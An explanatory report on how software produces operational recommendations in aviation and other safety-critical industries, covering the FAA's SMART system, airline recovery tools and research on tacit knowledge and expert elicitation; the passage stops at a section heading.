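# Tacit Knowledge and Contextual Judgement in Safety-Critical Operations, and the Limits of Automated Recommendations

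## Operational decisions and how automated recommendations are made

Airlines, railways, shipping companies, power grids and process plants such as refineries all follow a plan and have staff who change it when it stops working. An operational decision is a choice these staff make, while the system is running, about what to do next with its vehicles, people or equipment. They often make these decisions because of a disruption, which is an event such as a storm, a breakdown or an absent crew that makes the current plan unworkable. Control-room software has long shown operators the state of the system, and increasingly it also proposes actions. An automated recommendation is a specific action that software proposes and that a person may accept, change or reject.

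Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery*, published in October 2026, describes a common disruption, a late inbound aircraft. Staff in the airline's operations control centre, the room from which it monitors and changes the day's plan, find another aircraft for the next flight. Crew control must then check that the crew are qualified for the new assignment and that the revised times fit the rules on working hours. Dispatch must reassess the flight with the replacement aircraft and the current weather. The ground teams need details of the new aircraft and departure, and the aircraft needs a free gate that it fits. If the crew cannot work the assignment, staff must reconsider the choice of aircraft, and if conditions change during the checks, the checks start again.

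The parts of an operational plan must all work at the same time, which is difficult because each department can approve its own part of a plan that fails as a whole. One missing part can hold a flight at the gate. In November 2026, an outage hit the automated system Delta Air Lines uses to check the weight and balance of its aircraft, and more than 1,600 flights ran late, according to WSOC TV's *Expert shuts down concerns about airports using AI following recent airline issues* (2026).

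### Who decides

Several people share the decision about the late aircraft. The airline's operations controller chooses which aircraft flies which route and which flights to delay or cancel. The dispatcher plans the individual flight, including its route, fuel and the airports it could divert to. The captain decides whether to accept the aircraft and the plan, and commands the flight once it is under way. Air traffic controllers, who do not work for the airline and have no stake in whether its schedule recovers, keep aircraft a safe distance apart and clear them to take off, climb, turn and land.

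Traffic managers work above individual air traffic controllers and match the number of flights to the capacity available. In the United States they work at the Command Center of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, which also runs the country's air traffic control. According to the FAA, they can reroute flights or require a minimum number of miles between successive aircraft on the same path. They can also run a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports until the destination can take them, or order a ground stop, which halts departures altogether. An operations controller who has found an aircraft, a crew and a gate may still have to wait for a slot that only the traffic managers can give.

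Other industries divide the work similarly. On a railway, a controller decides which trains to hold, cut short or cancel, a signaller (in North America, a dispatcher) authorises trains to enter a section of track, and the driver runs the train. A ship's master has command on board, while company staff ashore plan voyages and port calls, and vessel traffic operators monitor traffic in crowded waters. On a power grid, system operators balance generation against demand, switch lines in and out of service, and give instructions to the operators of generating stations. In a process plant, the control-room operator adjusts temperatures, pressures and flows, field operators check and work the equipment by hand, and a shift supervisor usually decides whether to keep running. The time available for decisions varies a good deal. An operations controller may have half an hour to rebuild an afternoon's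 schedule, while a grid operator who has lost a major line may have a few minutes to respond.

### Alarms, forecasts, recommendations and automatic actions

Much of the software in these control rooms makes no recommendations. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a way to classify the software. It divides any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function heavily, lightly or not at all, independently of the other three.

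Applied to the late aircraft, the scheme separates four kinds of output that people tend to call "the system". A message that the crew will run out of permitted hours at 21:40 is an alarm. An estimate that the inbound aircraft will reach the gate at 14:50 is a forecast. Both come from the analysis of information, and neither selects an action. "Put aircraft 2 on the 14:00 flight" is a recommendation, because the software has selected an action. If the software reassigns the aircraft itself and sends the new gate to the ground crew, that is an automatic action. Power grids routinely use protective relays that automatically disconnect a faulty line in a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve it first.

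For the selection of decisions Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a ten-point scale:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Sets out all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
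| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it selects to do so |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Automated recommendations sit mainly at levels 3 to 5. At level 3, the software has already discarded some options, and a controller who sees three plans on a screen cannot easily tell what the others were. Level 6 counts as a recommendation only if someone has enough time to examine the proposal. The scale describes only formal authority, so a person who approves every suggestion within two seconds is at level 5 on paper but close to level 7 in practice.

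The three researchers used air traffic control as an example. They accepted a high degree of automation in gathering and analysing information, but advised much less for high-risk decisions.

### How software produces a recommendation

Three methods account for most recommendations in operations: optimisation, models learned from past data, and agents built on language models. Products often combine them.

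An optimiser needs an objective, a set of constraints and a procedure for searching. The objective is a number to make as small as possible, usually cost. The constraints are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. For the assignment of aircraft to flights, let x(f,a) equal 1 if aircraft a flies flight f, and 0 otherwise, and let y(f) equal 1 if the airline cancels flight f. Write c(f,a) for the cost of giving flight f to aircraft a, including any delay, and k(f) for the cost of cancelling. The optimiser then has to

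minimise Σ c(f,a)·x(f,a) + Σ k(f)·y(f)

subject to two basic conditions. For every flight f, the sum of x(f,a) over all aircraft plus y(f) must equal 1, so that each flight either gets exactly one aircraft or does not run. For any two flights f and g that overlap in time, x(f,a) + x(g,a) ≤ 1, so that no aircraft is in two places at once. Further constraints cover maintenance, crews and gates. Fuller models include several copies of each flight at different departure times, which turns the length of a delay into one of the choices.

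In an invented example, aircraft 1 is due to fly flight 20 at 14:00 but cannot leave before 15:30. Aircraft 2 is already at the airport, waiting to fly flight 30 at 15:00. Each minute of delay costs 100, exchanging the two aircraft costs 500 in extra handling, and cancelling either flight costs 40,000. Waiting for aircraft 1 delays flight 20 by 90 minutes and costs 9,000. Exchanging the aircraft lets flight 20 leave on time and delays flight 30 by 30 minutes, for a total of 3,500, so the optimiser recommends the exchange. If the crew of flight 30 must depart by 15:15 to stay within their permitted hours, the exchange also needs a reserve crew, which costs another 4,000. The exchange is still the best plan at 7,500. If the only reserve crew are not qualified on aircraft 1, the exchange is no longer possible and the optimiser recommends waiting, at 9,000.

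Several hundred flights can be combined into far too many plans to list, as a person could for two flights, so optimisers commonly use a method called branch and bound. The program first relaxes the problem by allowing fractions, as if half an aircraft could fly a route. This version is quick to solve, and its cost is a floor because no real plan can be cheaper. The program then splits the problem into two branches, for example by requiring aircraft 2 to fly flight 20 in one and forbidding it in the other, and calculates a floor for each. It discards any branch whose floor is higher than the cost of a complete plan it has already found. If the search finishes, it proves that no plan is cheaper than the best one found. If time runs out first, the program can still report how far its best plan might be from the cheapest.

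That proof applies only to the model. People have to supply the current position of every aircraft and crew, write each rule in a form that a computer can test, and assign a cost to everything that matters, including things that airlines do not normally price, such as a tight connection for a tired crew. If they leave out a cost, the optimiser treats it as zero, and if they leave out a rule, the optimiser can recommend a plan that breaks it.

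Developers build learned models from records instead of rules. Each record pairs what staff knew at the time (the weather, the airport, the hour, the aircraft type) with what happened afterwards, such as the length of the delay. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, and developers then test it on records they held back. The trained model produces a forecast. To produce a recommendation, developers can have the software predict the result of each available action and rank the actions, or train a model to copy what past controllers did in similar situations. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions in a simulator and receives rewards for good results.

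To predict how an action will turn out, a model needs many records of similar situations and a consistently measured outcome. To rank actions, it also needs an estimate of what would have happened if the controller had chosen differently, which the records do not directly contain. Suppose that controllers at an airline swap aircraft mostly when the swap looks easy. The records will then show swaps going well, and a model trained on them may recommend swaps in cases where an experienced controller would have seen trouble and waited. Developers can partly correct for this if the records include the reasons why the case looked easy, but often the controllers never wrote those reasons down. A model trained to copy past decisions does not need to estimate the results of untried actions, but it learns the controllers' bad habits along with the good ones. A model can also be trained in a simulator,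 but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches the real operation.

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, works through a task in steps and calls other software. The operator, or an automatic trigger, gives it a request, such as finding a way to run flight 20, which has no aircraft. The model writes a query to the fleet database, and the program runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model might then call an optimiser with the relevant flights and constraints, check the resulting plan against the crew system, run the optimiser again if the plan does not work for a crew, and write a recommendation with reasons. The optimiser does the arithmetic, while the language model chooses which tools to use, with what inputs and in what order.

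Agents are attractive because they can use information that never reaches a database field. An optimiser cannot use an engineer's note that a repair will "probably" be done by three, or an email about a closed taxiway, until somebody turns it into a number or a constraint, and a language model can do that. The agent needs access to the tools, up-to-date data, written instructions about what the airline wants, and limits on what it may do by itself. Permission to change the roster or message a crew moves it up the ten-point scale, however the product is marketed. Its written reasons need some care because they are text generated by the model and can differ from the calculation that produced the plan.

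### SMART, the FAA's traffic planning system

The main example in use in late 2026 is in air traffic management. On 22 June 2026, the FAA announced in *MODERN SKIES* (2026) a contract with Air Space Intelligence for two linked systems. Flow Management Data and Services is to become the Command Center's core technical system. It estimates traffic and capacity from flight plans, airline schedules and live aircraft positions. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), an addition to it, coordinates schedules and routes before aircraft depart. The FAA complained that its staff react to bottlenecks they could predict, and that controllers often have to piece together information on weather and airport capacity from numerous screens and spreadsheets.

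The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes the system as a "planning layer" beside the agency's existing tools. Airlines and the FAA often plan from different data and on different timelines, so they may not discover a conflict until a flight is at the gate, taxiing or already in the air. SMART is meant to give everyone the same information earlier and to update its forecasts and recommendations throughout the day. The "conflicts" it looks for are mismatches between demand and capacity, such as too many flights due through one piece of airspace in the same hour. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart in the air.

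Limited use of SMART began around Washington, DC, on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the system draws on roughly 200 sources of data, among them the weather, the routes aircraft are flying, how heavy traffic is and how many controllers are available, and that FAA staff can use it to consider changes hours or days ahead. On 10 November, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports.

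Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reports that FAA specialists at the SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. According to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes the technology site Ars Technica, local air traffic controllers make this decision. The difference matters to controllers, who may or may not be free to decline a reroute that a manager has already accepted.

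On the scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, SMART is highly automated in gathering and analysing information but reaches only about level 4 for decisions. This is cautious in principle, but recommendations reach local managers from the Command Center with the approval of specialists in Washington, so rejecting one may feel more like overruling colleagues than correcting a computer.

The FAA reports that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per rerouted flight. Over the 50 days between launch and announcement, that is three to four flights a day and about 30 hours of flying time in total. These savings are useful but small in scale. The averages are the agency's own and cover only the flights it rerouted. The published figures do not include a comparison with similar days before SMART, any effects on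 other flights, or the number of recommendations that specialists or managers turned down. The number turned down would be the best evidence of whether human review has any effect. The FAA also described a cargo flight into Dallas-Fort Worth for which SMART had found a shorter and faster route, but did not identify the flight.

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association said that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the programme (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). Airlines took part and largely support it, although some in the industry doubted that it was mature enough. Controllers know which reroutes create extra work in the next sector, so a development team that leaves them out has to find these problems in the data or discover them once the system is in service.

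More than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend SMART until the agency had answered their questions. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The lawmakers asked which AI models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked how much weight controllers should give its advice, whether controllers can reject or change that advice after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records these overrides. Another question was whether the Department of Transportation had classed SMART as "high-impact" AI, for which federal policy requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training.

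Lawmakers believed a 90-day evaluation would come before the FAA deployed AI-assisted traffic management nationwide, but the expansion came on day 50. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, noted that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training, and put the wider contract with Air Space Intelligence at $875 million over 12 years. Two weeks later, House Democrats were still asking for details on testing, training and oversight (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

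*Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia said a conversation with the FAA's Administrator had eased some of his concerns. Without published test results, outsiders cannot tell whether SMART's recommendations come from an optimiser, a learned model or a mixture, so they cannot easily say where it is likely to go wrong. There is no public evidence that SMART has caused harm, and WSOC TV reported that the nationwide ground stop of November 2026 was unrelated to AI.

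### Recovery tools for airlines

Airlines buy most of their recovery software from specialist suppliers, which also provide most of the public information about it. In October 2026 the aviation technology company SITA agreed to buy Flightscape, the airline operations software business of the training company CAE, at a valuation of US$500 million. Flightscape covers flight planning, crew management, operations control and ground activities. SITA says more than 90 airlines use the software daily. CAE says its crew tools can repair disrupted assignments and that customers can configure the rules for regulatory, labour and company requirements. Airways Magazine points out that CAE wrote this description, which appears in an IBM product directory, and that IBM has not validated the software's performance.

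Configurable rules let a single product serve airlines with different union agreements, but each airline must enter its rules correctly and keep them up to date. A buyer that owns the software for aircraft, crew and flight planning could in principle make all three work from one version of the plan, which they lack in the case of the late aircraft. SITA presents the purchase in roughly those terms, as closing a gap between the information the industry shares and the systems airlines use to make decisions. The sale should close in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

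AI agents are at an earlier stage. Jeppesen ForeFlight, which sells flight-planning software, announced three agents for its Airflow platform on 6 October 2026. One helps crew members exchange trips, and another helps planners build crew schedules. The third, Augmented Ops Control, evaluates possible responses when an aircraft or crew becomes unavailable. The company says this system can consider fatigue, reserve coverage, cost and crew connections, that it explains its recommendations, and that people remain responsible for acting on them. Ryan (2026) reported in *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* that the company was still looking for operators to join a development phase, with a broader rollout expected in early 2027. As of late 2026, these claims describe the product's intended capabilities, and airlines have not yet reported results.

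### The argument against replacement

SMART's designers and the airline suppliers all say that people keep the final decision. Many operators and safety researchers think it has to stay that way, and their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Good operational decisions need knowledge of four kinds: tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person cannot fully put into words; knowledge of the particular situation; knowledge of safety margins, meaning how much distance to keep from a limit or from harm; and knowledge of what the law requires.
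2. Recommendation systems lack some of this knowledge.
3. Therefore they cannot replace experienced people.

The case of the late aircraft involves all four kinds. An operations controller may sense that the promised arrival time is too optimistic without being able to say why. She may know from a phone call that the replacement aircraft has a fault nobody has logged yet. She has to judge whether a crew due to finish ten minutes within its permitted hours has enough margin for another delay, and whether the flight can legally depart if the captain says he is tired.

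Each step of the argument can be challenged. Software might reach good decisions without knowing what people know, just as an optimiser can find the cheapest exchange of aircraft without understanding the operation. The second step describes current systems, and some of the knowledge they lack may only need to be written down or supplied through a data feed. The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that experienced people have the missing knowledge and apply it reliably enough under pressure to outweigh the mistakes that they make and a machine would not. Finally, "replace" could mean anything from letting software decide routine aircraft exchanges overnight to running an operations control centre with nobody in it.

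## Tacit knowledge in operational work

An operations controller who doubts a promised arrival time but cannot say why is relying on tacit knowledge. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but cannot describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

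Polanyi also used the example of a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering into the direction in which they are falling, and for a given lean the curvature they need is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off. Polanyi concluded that knowing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the skill. He also argued that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, because someone using a manual has to know how to apply it.

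People in industry use the term more loosely, for at least three different things. The first is knowledge that nobody has written down yet, such as which gate floods in heavy rain. Strictly speaking, this is explicit knowledge, since any controller could state it if asked. The second is knowledge that people have but can't put into words, although a scientist might work it out, such as how to balance a bicycle. The third is knowledge that nobody could ever state in full. An airline that fears losing tacit knowledge when its senior controllers retire might need only a few weeks of interviews, or it might have a problem that interviews can't solve, depending on which kind of knowledge it means.

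### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career studying how scientists pass skills to one another. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, he argued that we can make sense of tacit knowledge only once we understand explicit knowledge. He divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, relational, somatic and collective, according to what prevents people from stating it.

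Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort, according to Chicago Reference's summary of Collins's book on the subject. It may go undescribed because nobody asked, or because people assumed everyone knew it, preferred to keep it to themselves, or did not realise that it mattered. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a case of the last kind. Scientists who tried to build an early type of carbon dioxide laser from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups in contact with a successful laboratory copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short and its inductance low, but a group could follow the habit without understanding inductance. The explanation was published later.

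In an airline, the equivalent is knowing which station (an airport where the airline has ground staff) can turn an aircraft round in 25 minutes when the schedule allows 40. The airline can make this knowledge available to software by asking the controllers or by measuring turnaround times. Ground crews tend to use the time they have, so the average will be about 40 minutes both at a station that could manage 25 and at one that could not. The difference appears only when the inbound aircraft was late and the staff had a reason to hurry, so an analyst has to know to look at those turnarounds.

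Somatic tacit knowledge is hard to put into words because of how the human body and brain work. A field operator in a refinery may walk past a pump and hear that something is wrong, but can say little more than that it sounds "rough", because people cannot inspect their own hearing. Engineers can measure the pump's vibration, and damaged bearings and vapour bubbles in the liquid each produce a recognisable pattern. To detect such faults, a machine needs only a microphone or a vibration sensor in the right place and enough recordings of pumps that later failed. Well-maintained pumps seldom fail, so the recordings may be harder to obtain than the sensor.

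Collective tacit knowledge belongs to groups, and people acquire it by living or working in them. For example, a controller rings the maintenance supervisor to ask about a repair. He usually replies with a time and a complaint, but this time he says "fine". From the supervisor on the next shift, that reply would mean that the repair was going well. But the controller has worked with this supervisor for years, and she takes it to mean that the repair is going badly and that he does not want to discuss it in front of his team.

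Writing down what this supervisor means by "fine" would make that one fact explicit, but the skill is to keep getting such things right as staff change, jokes wear out and a new manager makes people more guarded. Collins and a colleague have distinguished actions that people can perform the same way every time, such as a salute, from those whose form must change with the social setting, such as a greeting. Closing a valve is close to a salute, while telling a tired colleague that he has missed something is more like a greeting. To make this kind of knowledge available to a machine, the group would have to keep giving it access to their conversations and information about how things turned out for as long as they used it.

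Collins considers relational tacit knowledge the least theoretically interesting of the three kinds. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, examines it because it shows how unclear the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. A secret, for instance, is tacit only in relation to the people who do not share it. Relational knowledge is probably the most useful kind for an operations control centre because it is the easiest to collect, but it is also the kind staff have most reason to withhold. If a station manager admits that a 25-minute turnaround is possible, planners may build it into next season's schedule.

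### The argument from tacitness

Many people who doubt that software can match experienced operators have an argument like this in mind:

1. Experienced operators make good decisions partly by using knowledge they cannot state.
2. Software can use only knowledge that somebody has stated.
3. Therefore software cannot use that part of the operators' knowledge.

The first premise is true, but people often support it with examples of knowledge that workers have not yet stated, which interviews could collect. The argument needs examples of knowledge that workers cannot state, such as the cases of the pump and the supervisor.

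The second premise describes the software of the 1980s and 1990s well. Developers of "expert systems" interviewed specialists and turned their answers into coded rules. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that these programs described human practices from the outside and missed things insiders understood, such as when it is legitimate to break a rule. Economists found the same limit in the labour market, and in 2014 David Autor used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people perform without knowing the rules they follow. The paradox helped to explain why computers took over calculation and record-keeping long before they could do work that called for judgement or common sense.

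Machine learning makes the second premise false as a general claim. *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (Autor, 2022) uses chairs as an example. A definition that requires four legs and a back excludes stools, but one loose enough to include stools also includes tables. Nobody has written a set of rules that works, yet a program trained on labelled photographs can identify chairs with high accuracy. A model can learn to recognise a failing pump in the same way, from recordings labelled with what happened next, without anyone defining "rough".

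The premise still holds for optimisers, so an airline that buys one must first put much of its controllers' knowledge into words or numbers. Anyone who claims that "the system" cannot have tacit knowledge should therefore specify the type of system.

Autor argues that computers now have tacit knowledge too, which he calls "Polanyi's revenge". A trained program has rules of a sort, but they are spread over a large number of internal weights, and people can almost never learn them from the program. Suppose a learned model predicts that an aircraft will arrive at 15:20, while a controller has a feeling that it will be nearer 15:40. Neither prediction comes with reasons that can be checked. The only way to choose between them is to compare how often each has been right in similar conditions. To do that, the airline has to record the controller's hunches as carefully as the model's forecasts,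 but few people write down a hunch before they know whether it was correct.

Even where the conclusion holds, software will not necessarily decide less well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that chess grandmasters see the board as a whole in a way that programs could not reproduce, and he became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat one. Collins points out that the programs that proved him wrong won by calculating a little further ahead and estimating the strength of the resulting positions, without acquiring the grandmasters' perception. This applies only partly to operations, because chess has fixed rules and every piece is visible, whereas much of what matters when things go wrong at an airport does not appear on anyone's screen.

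### What leaves no record

The second premise is much harder to refute in a weaker form, which holds that software can use only knowledge that has left some trace in the data it receives. In an invented example, an inbound aircraft is late on 100 afternoons, and the recorded data look identical each time. The aircraft arrives when promised on 70 afternoons and much later than promised on the other 30. A model given only those data must make the same forecast every time, and its best forecast is a 30% chance that the aircraft will miss the promised time. If the airline always relies on the promised time, it is wrong on 30 afternoons.

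The controller also speaks to the outstation by telephone. From the way people answer, she suspects trouble on 27 of the afternoons and is right on 20. She misses 10 slips and raises 7 false alarms, making 17 errors in all. More data of the same kind will never close this gap, because the information she uses is in the telephone calls. Recordings of the calls might close it. Her access to the calls helps only if she interprets them well. If she had suspected trouble on 20 afternoons and been right on 8, she would have made 34 errors (22 missed slips and 12 false alarms), and the airline would have done better to ignore her.

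Some operational knowledge leaves little or no trace. Staff seldom record what they smelled, felt or noticed on a walk round the plant. Trouble that an operator prevented does not appear in the incident log, which may show only an unexplained extra delay or a tank that was drained early. Where traces do exist, companies may not use them. Process plants keep databases called historians, which can record operators' interactions with the control system as well as temperatures and pressures. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of whether operators' behaviour can predict correct responses to alarms, reports that little research has examined these interaction records as a way to predict errors. What software can learn therefore depends partly on what companies have decided to record and study.

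### Belonging to a working group

Collins and Thorne argue that some of the most important traces exist only in conversation among people who trust each other. Their evidence comes from a 2014 study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it competently, and one of the group praised its text, equations and figures. They still decided not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the references kept returning to the same few sources, and something about the style was wrong. The physicists had learned to notice these signs over years of talk within their field, and they knew that relying on them might occasionally mean missing a scientist of Einstein's calibre.

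A large language model is trained on the journals but has no access to the spoken discussion, so Collins and Thorne conclude that it cannot make this kind of judgement reliably. They also question whether such models reason at all, which is a separate dispute. The argument about access holds even if the models reason perfectly, because reasoning cannot recover a remark that the model never received.

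This may apply less to a control room than to physics. Research scientists work at the edge of what anyone knows and may wait decades to learn who was right. An operations controller handles broadly similar problems every week and finds out by evening whether the plan worked, so more of her knowledge should show up in records of what she did and what followed. Many control rooms also already record their telephone and radio traffic. However, membership affects what people are told. A dispatcher might tell a colleague that a captain is having a hard time at home, but would not type it into a system that keeps logs.

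Collins and Thorne accept that developers could place a language model inside an expert community and let it learn from the conversation, as Collins did over 45 years among gravitational wave physicists. They expect something would still be missing. Collins came to understand the physicists' field, but he never served the general apprenticeship in physics that they had. They also worry about quality, because expert groups control who takes part in their discussions, and a model fed with uncontrolled speech would have no such filter. An operator would probably face practical obstacles first. Staff and their unions would have to agree to the listening, and people who know that a machine is listening may stop saying the things it was meant to learn from.

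### Drawing knowledge out of experts

Experts who are asked in general terms how they decide tend to recite the procedure or credit experience. Researchers have developed better methods, many of which are known as cognitive task analysis. In a think-aloud session, the expert says each thought aloud while working on a problem. In concept mapping, the expert and an interviewer draw the ideas in a field and the links between them. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published in 1989, an interviewer asks the expert about one real event in great detail. The method grew out of Klein's studies of fire commanders, which also led to his account of recognition-primed decisions.

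An interview usually takes about two hours. Versions of the method differ slightly, but the steps are broadly these, illustrated here with an invented case:

1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer asks for an event in which the expert personally made the decisions and in which her experience changed the result. A controller picks a snowy afternoon when she cancelled the 18:10 departure at 16:30, well before anyone else thought it necessary.
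2. **Hear the story.** She tells it from beginning to end without interruption. The interviewer then tells it back, and she corrects the mistakes and adds what she had left out.
3. **Build a timeline.** Together they put the events in order and mark each point at which her view of the situation changed or she could have acted differently. One of these is a call to the station at 16:10.
4. **Go deeper at each point.** The interviewer asks what she saw and heard, what she expected to happen next, what she was trying to achieve and which other options she considered. She remembers that the station had stopped giving her times for de-icing and had started telling her how many aircraft were in the queue. To her this meant that they had lost control of it.
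5. **Ask what if.** Would she have waited if they had given her a time? What would somebody in their first month have done? She would have waited, and a newcomer would have been watching the weather forecast.

The controller reports particular details and never has to state a general rule. The analyst then compares these details across many interviews to find the cues that experts share. In 1993 Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter described using the method with nurses who care for premature babies and who often spotted infections early. When asked directly how they did this, the nurses tended to speak of intuition, but the interviews produced a list of specific signs, more than a third of which did not appear in the medical literature of the time.

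These interviews recover relational knowledge well. They can also turn a feeling into something a company can measure, such as whether the station is still giving times. They work less well for somatic knowledge, since an operator can report that the pump sounded rough but cannot convey the sound itself. They capture memorable incidents better than the small adjustments that keep daily operations normal. They also record only one person's view of a group at one time, which goes out of date.

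A deeper problem is that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a study reported in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers took the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. The controller may likewise have come up with the clue about the de-icing queue afterwards, in good faith. Her employer could check recorded calls from other snowy days to see whether stations that stop giving times do fall further behind. Few interview studies make such a check, and a developer who bases software directly on the interview results will build in any errors.

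### Recent work on capturing expertise for AI

Interviews are slow and depend on what experts can put into words, so researchers have begun to ask whether a language model could extract the knowledge from what experts do. The best direct comparison of the two methods comes from school mathematics. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 short tutoring conversations, each ending with a pupil's mistake. Every conversation came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The model then wrote a list of the steps the experts seemed to follow in their thinking. The study compared this list with a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from cognitive task analysis interviews with four expert tutors.

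The researchers then tested the guidance on 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. Each person read one version or none, then replied to pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. Novices without guidance scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. The gap was 0.43 with the interview-based framework and disappeared (−0.09) with the guidance drawn from the conversations.

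Two other results help to explain the advantage. GPT-4o also wrote guidance from its training alone, without seeing any conversations, and this left a gap of 0.48, about the same as the experts' framework did. What the experts said in interviews may therefore have been little more useful than what was already in print. The model's advantage over the framework also disappeared when the researchers made it fit its findings into three steps, as the framework did. A company that condenses expert knowledge into a one-page checklist might lose much of it in the same way.

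However, the gain was mostly in tone. Novices with the conversation-based guidance wrote replies that scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those of novices with the experts' framework, but the difference in usefulness was too small to be reliable. The scores measure how good a reply looks, and nobody tested whether pupils learned more. The interviews did not use the critical decision method, a stronger form of interviewing that might have done better. Cho and colleagues also had an expert's and a novice's response to the same situation, together with everything both of them could see. Control rooms rarely keep such pairs. An airline could produce them in a training simulator, but its ordinary logs would record only what the controller did and not the telephone call that prompted it.

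Other tests have used substitutes for real work. In *Tacit Knowledge Extraction via Logic Augmented Generation and Active Inference*, Lamazzi, Gangemi and colleagues (2026) converted repair procedures into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that software can query, and report that their method made the graph more complete. They took the procedures from instructional videos, whose makers had already decided what a learner needed to know. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an AI agent questioned simulated employees to reconstruct descriptions of database tables that were scattered around a company. It recovered 94.9% of the content, often without reaching the employee who had first known it. This is the simplest kind of relational knowledge, and the simulated employees had no work schedule that answering questions could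 disrupt.

In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that unwritten professional standards have to be drawn out of people before an AI system can apply them. They carried out case studies with organisations in educational assessment, healthcare and the prediction of financial distress. At a public audit office, inconsistencies in the written criteria came to light when auditors worked with the model's output, and the office refined the criteria. This suggests that control rooms could elicit tacit knowledge with little effort by recording what controllers say is wrong with a proposed plan. A controller may find this easy to say even if she cannot explain how she chooses a plan.

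Much of the other recent work consists of proposals. *Expert Mind* (2026) describes an energy-sector design that would gather experts' knowledge through think-aloud sessions and structured interviews and store it for retrieval. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that AI systems should track over long periods how experts sense weak signals of trouble, and proposes a new profession, the "cognitive operations manager", to look after them. The paper does not test whether the signals can be captured. Developers have meanwhile built at least one air traffic agent from expert interviews.

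In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who do skilled physical work in laboratories and at field sites. In their opinion, AI could not match their tacit knowledge. For example, the delicate fuel capsules used in nuclear fusion research can feel right or wrong when held with precision tools. Hou and colleagues point out that language models cannot learn unwritten knowledge from text, and that video would not capture touch either. This is a sound point about text and video, but it leaves open what a force sensor in the tool might detect. Seven of the 12 scientists used AI only sporadically or rarely, and none had compared a system's performance with their own. They were more interested in assistants that would monitor a running experiment or organise the laboratory's records.

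## When experience produces reliable judgement

Tacit knowledge can be wrong without its owner noticing. An operations controller may sense that a repair will overrun because she has learned the signs over twenty years, or only because the last two overran. Both feel much the same to her. Psychologists can explain fairly well how experience produces quick, sound decisions and when it fails to, although much of their evidence comes from outside transport.

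### The recognition-primed decision model

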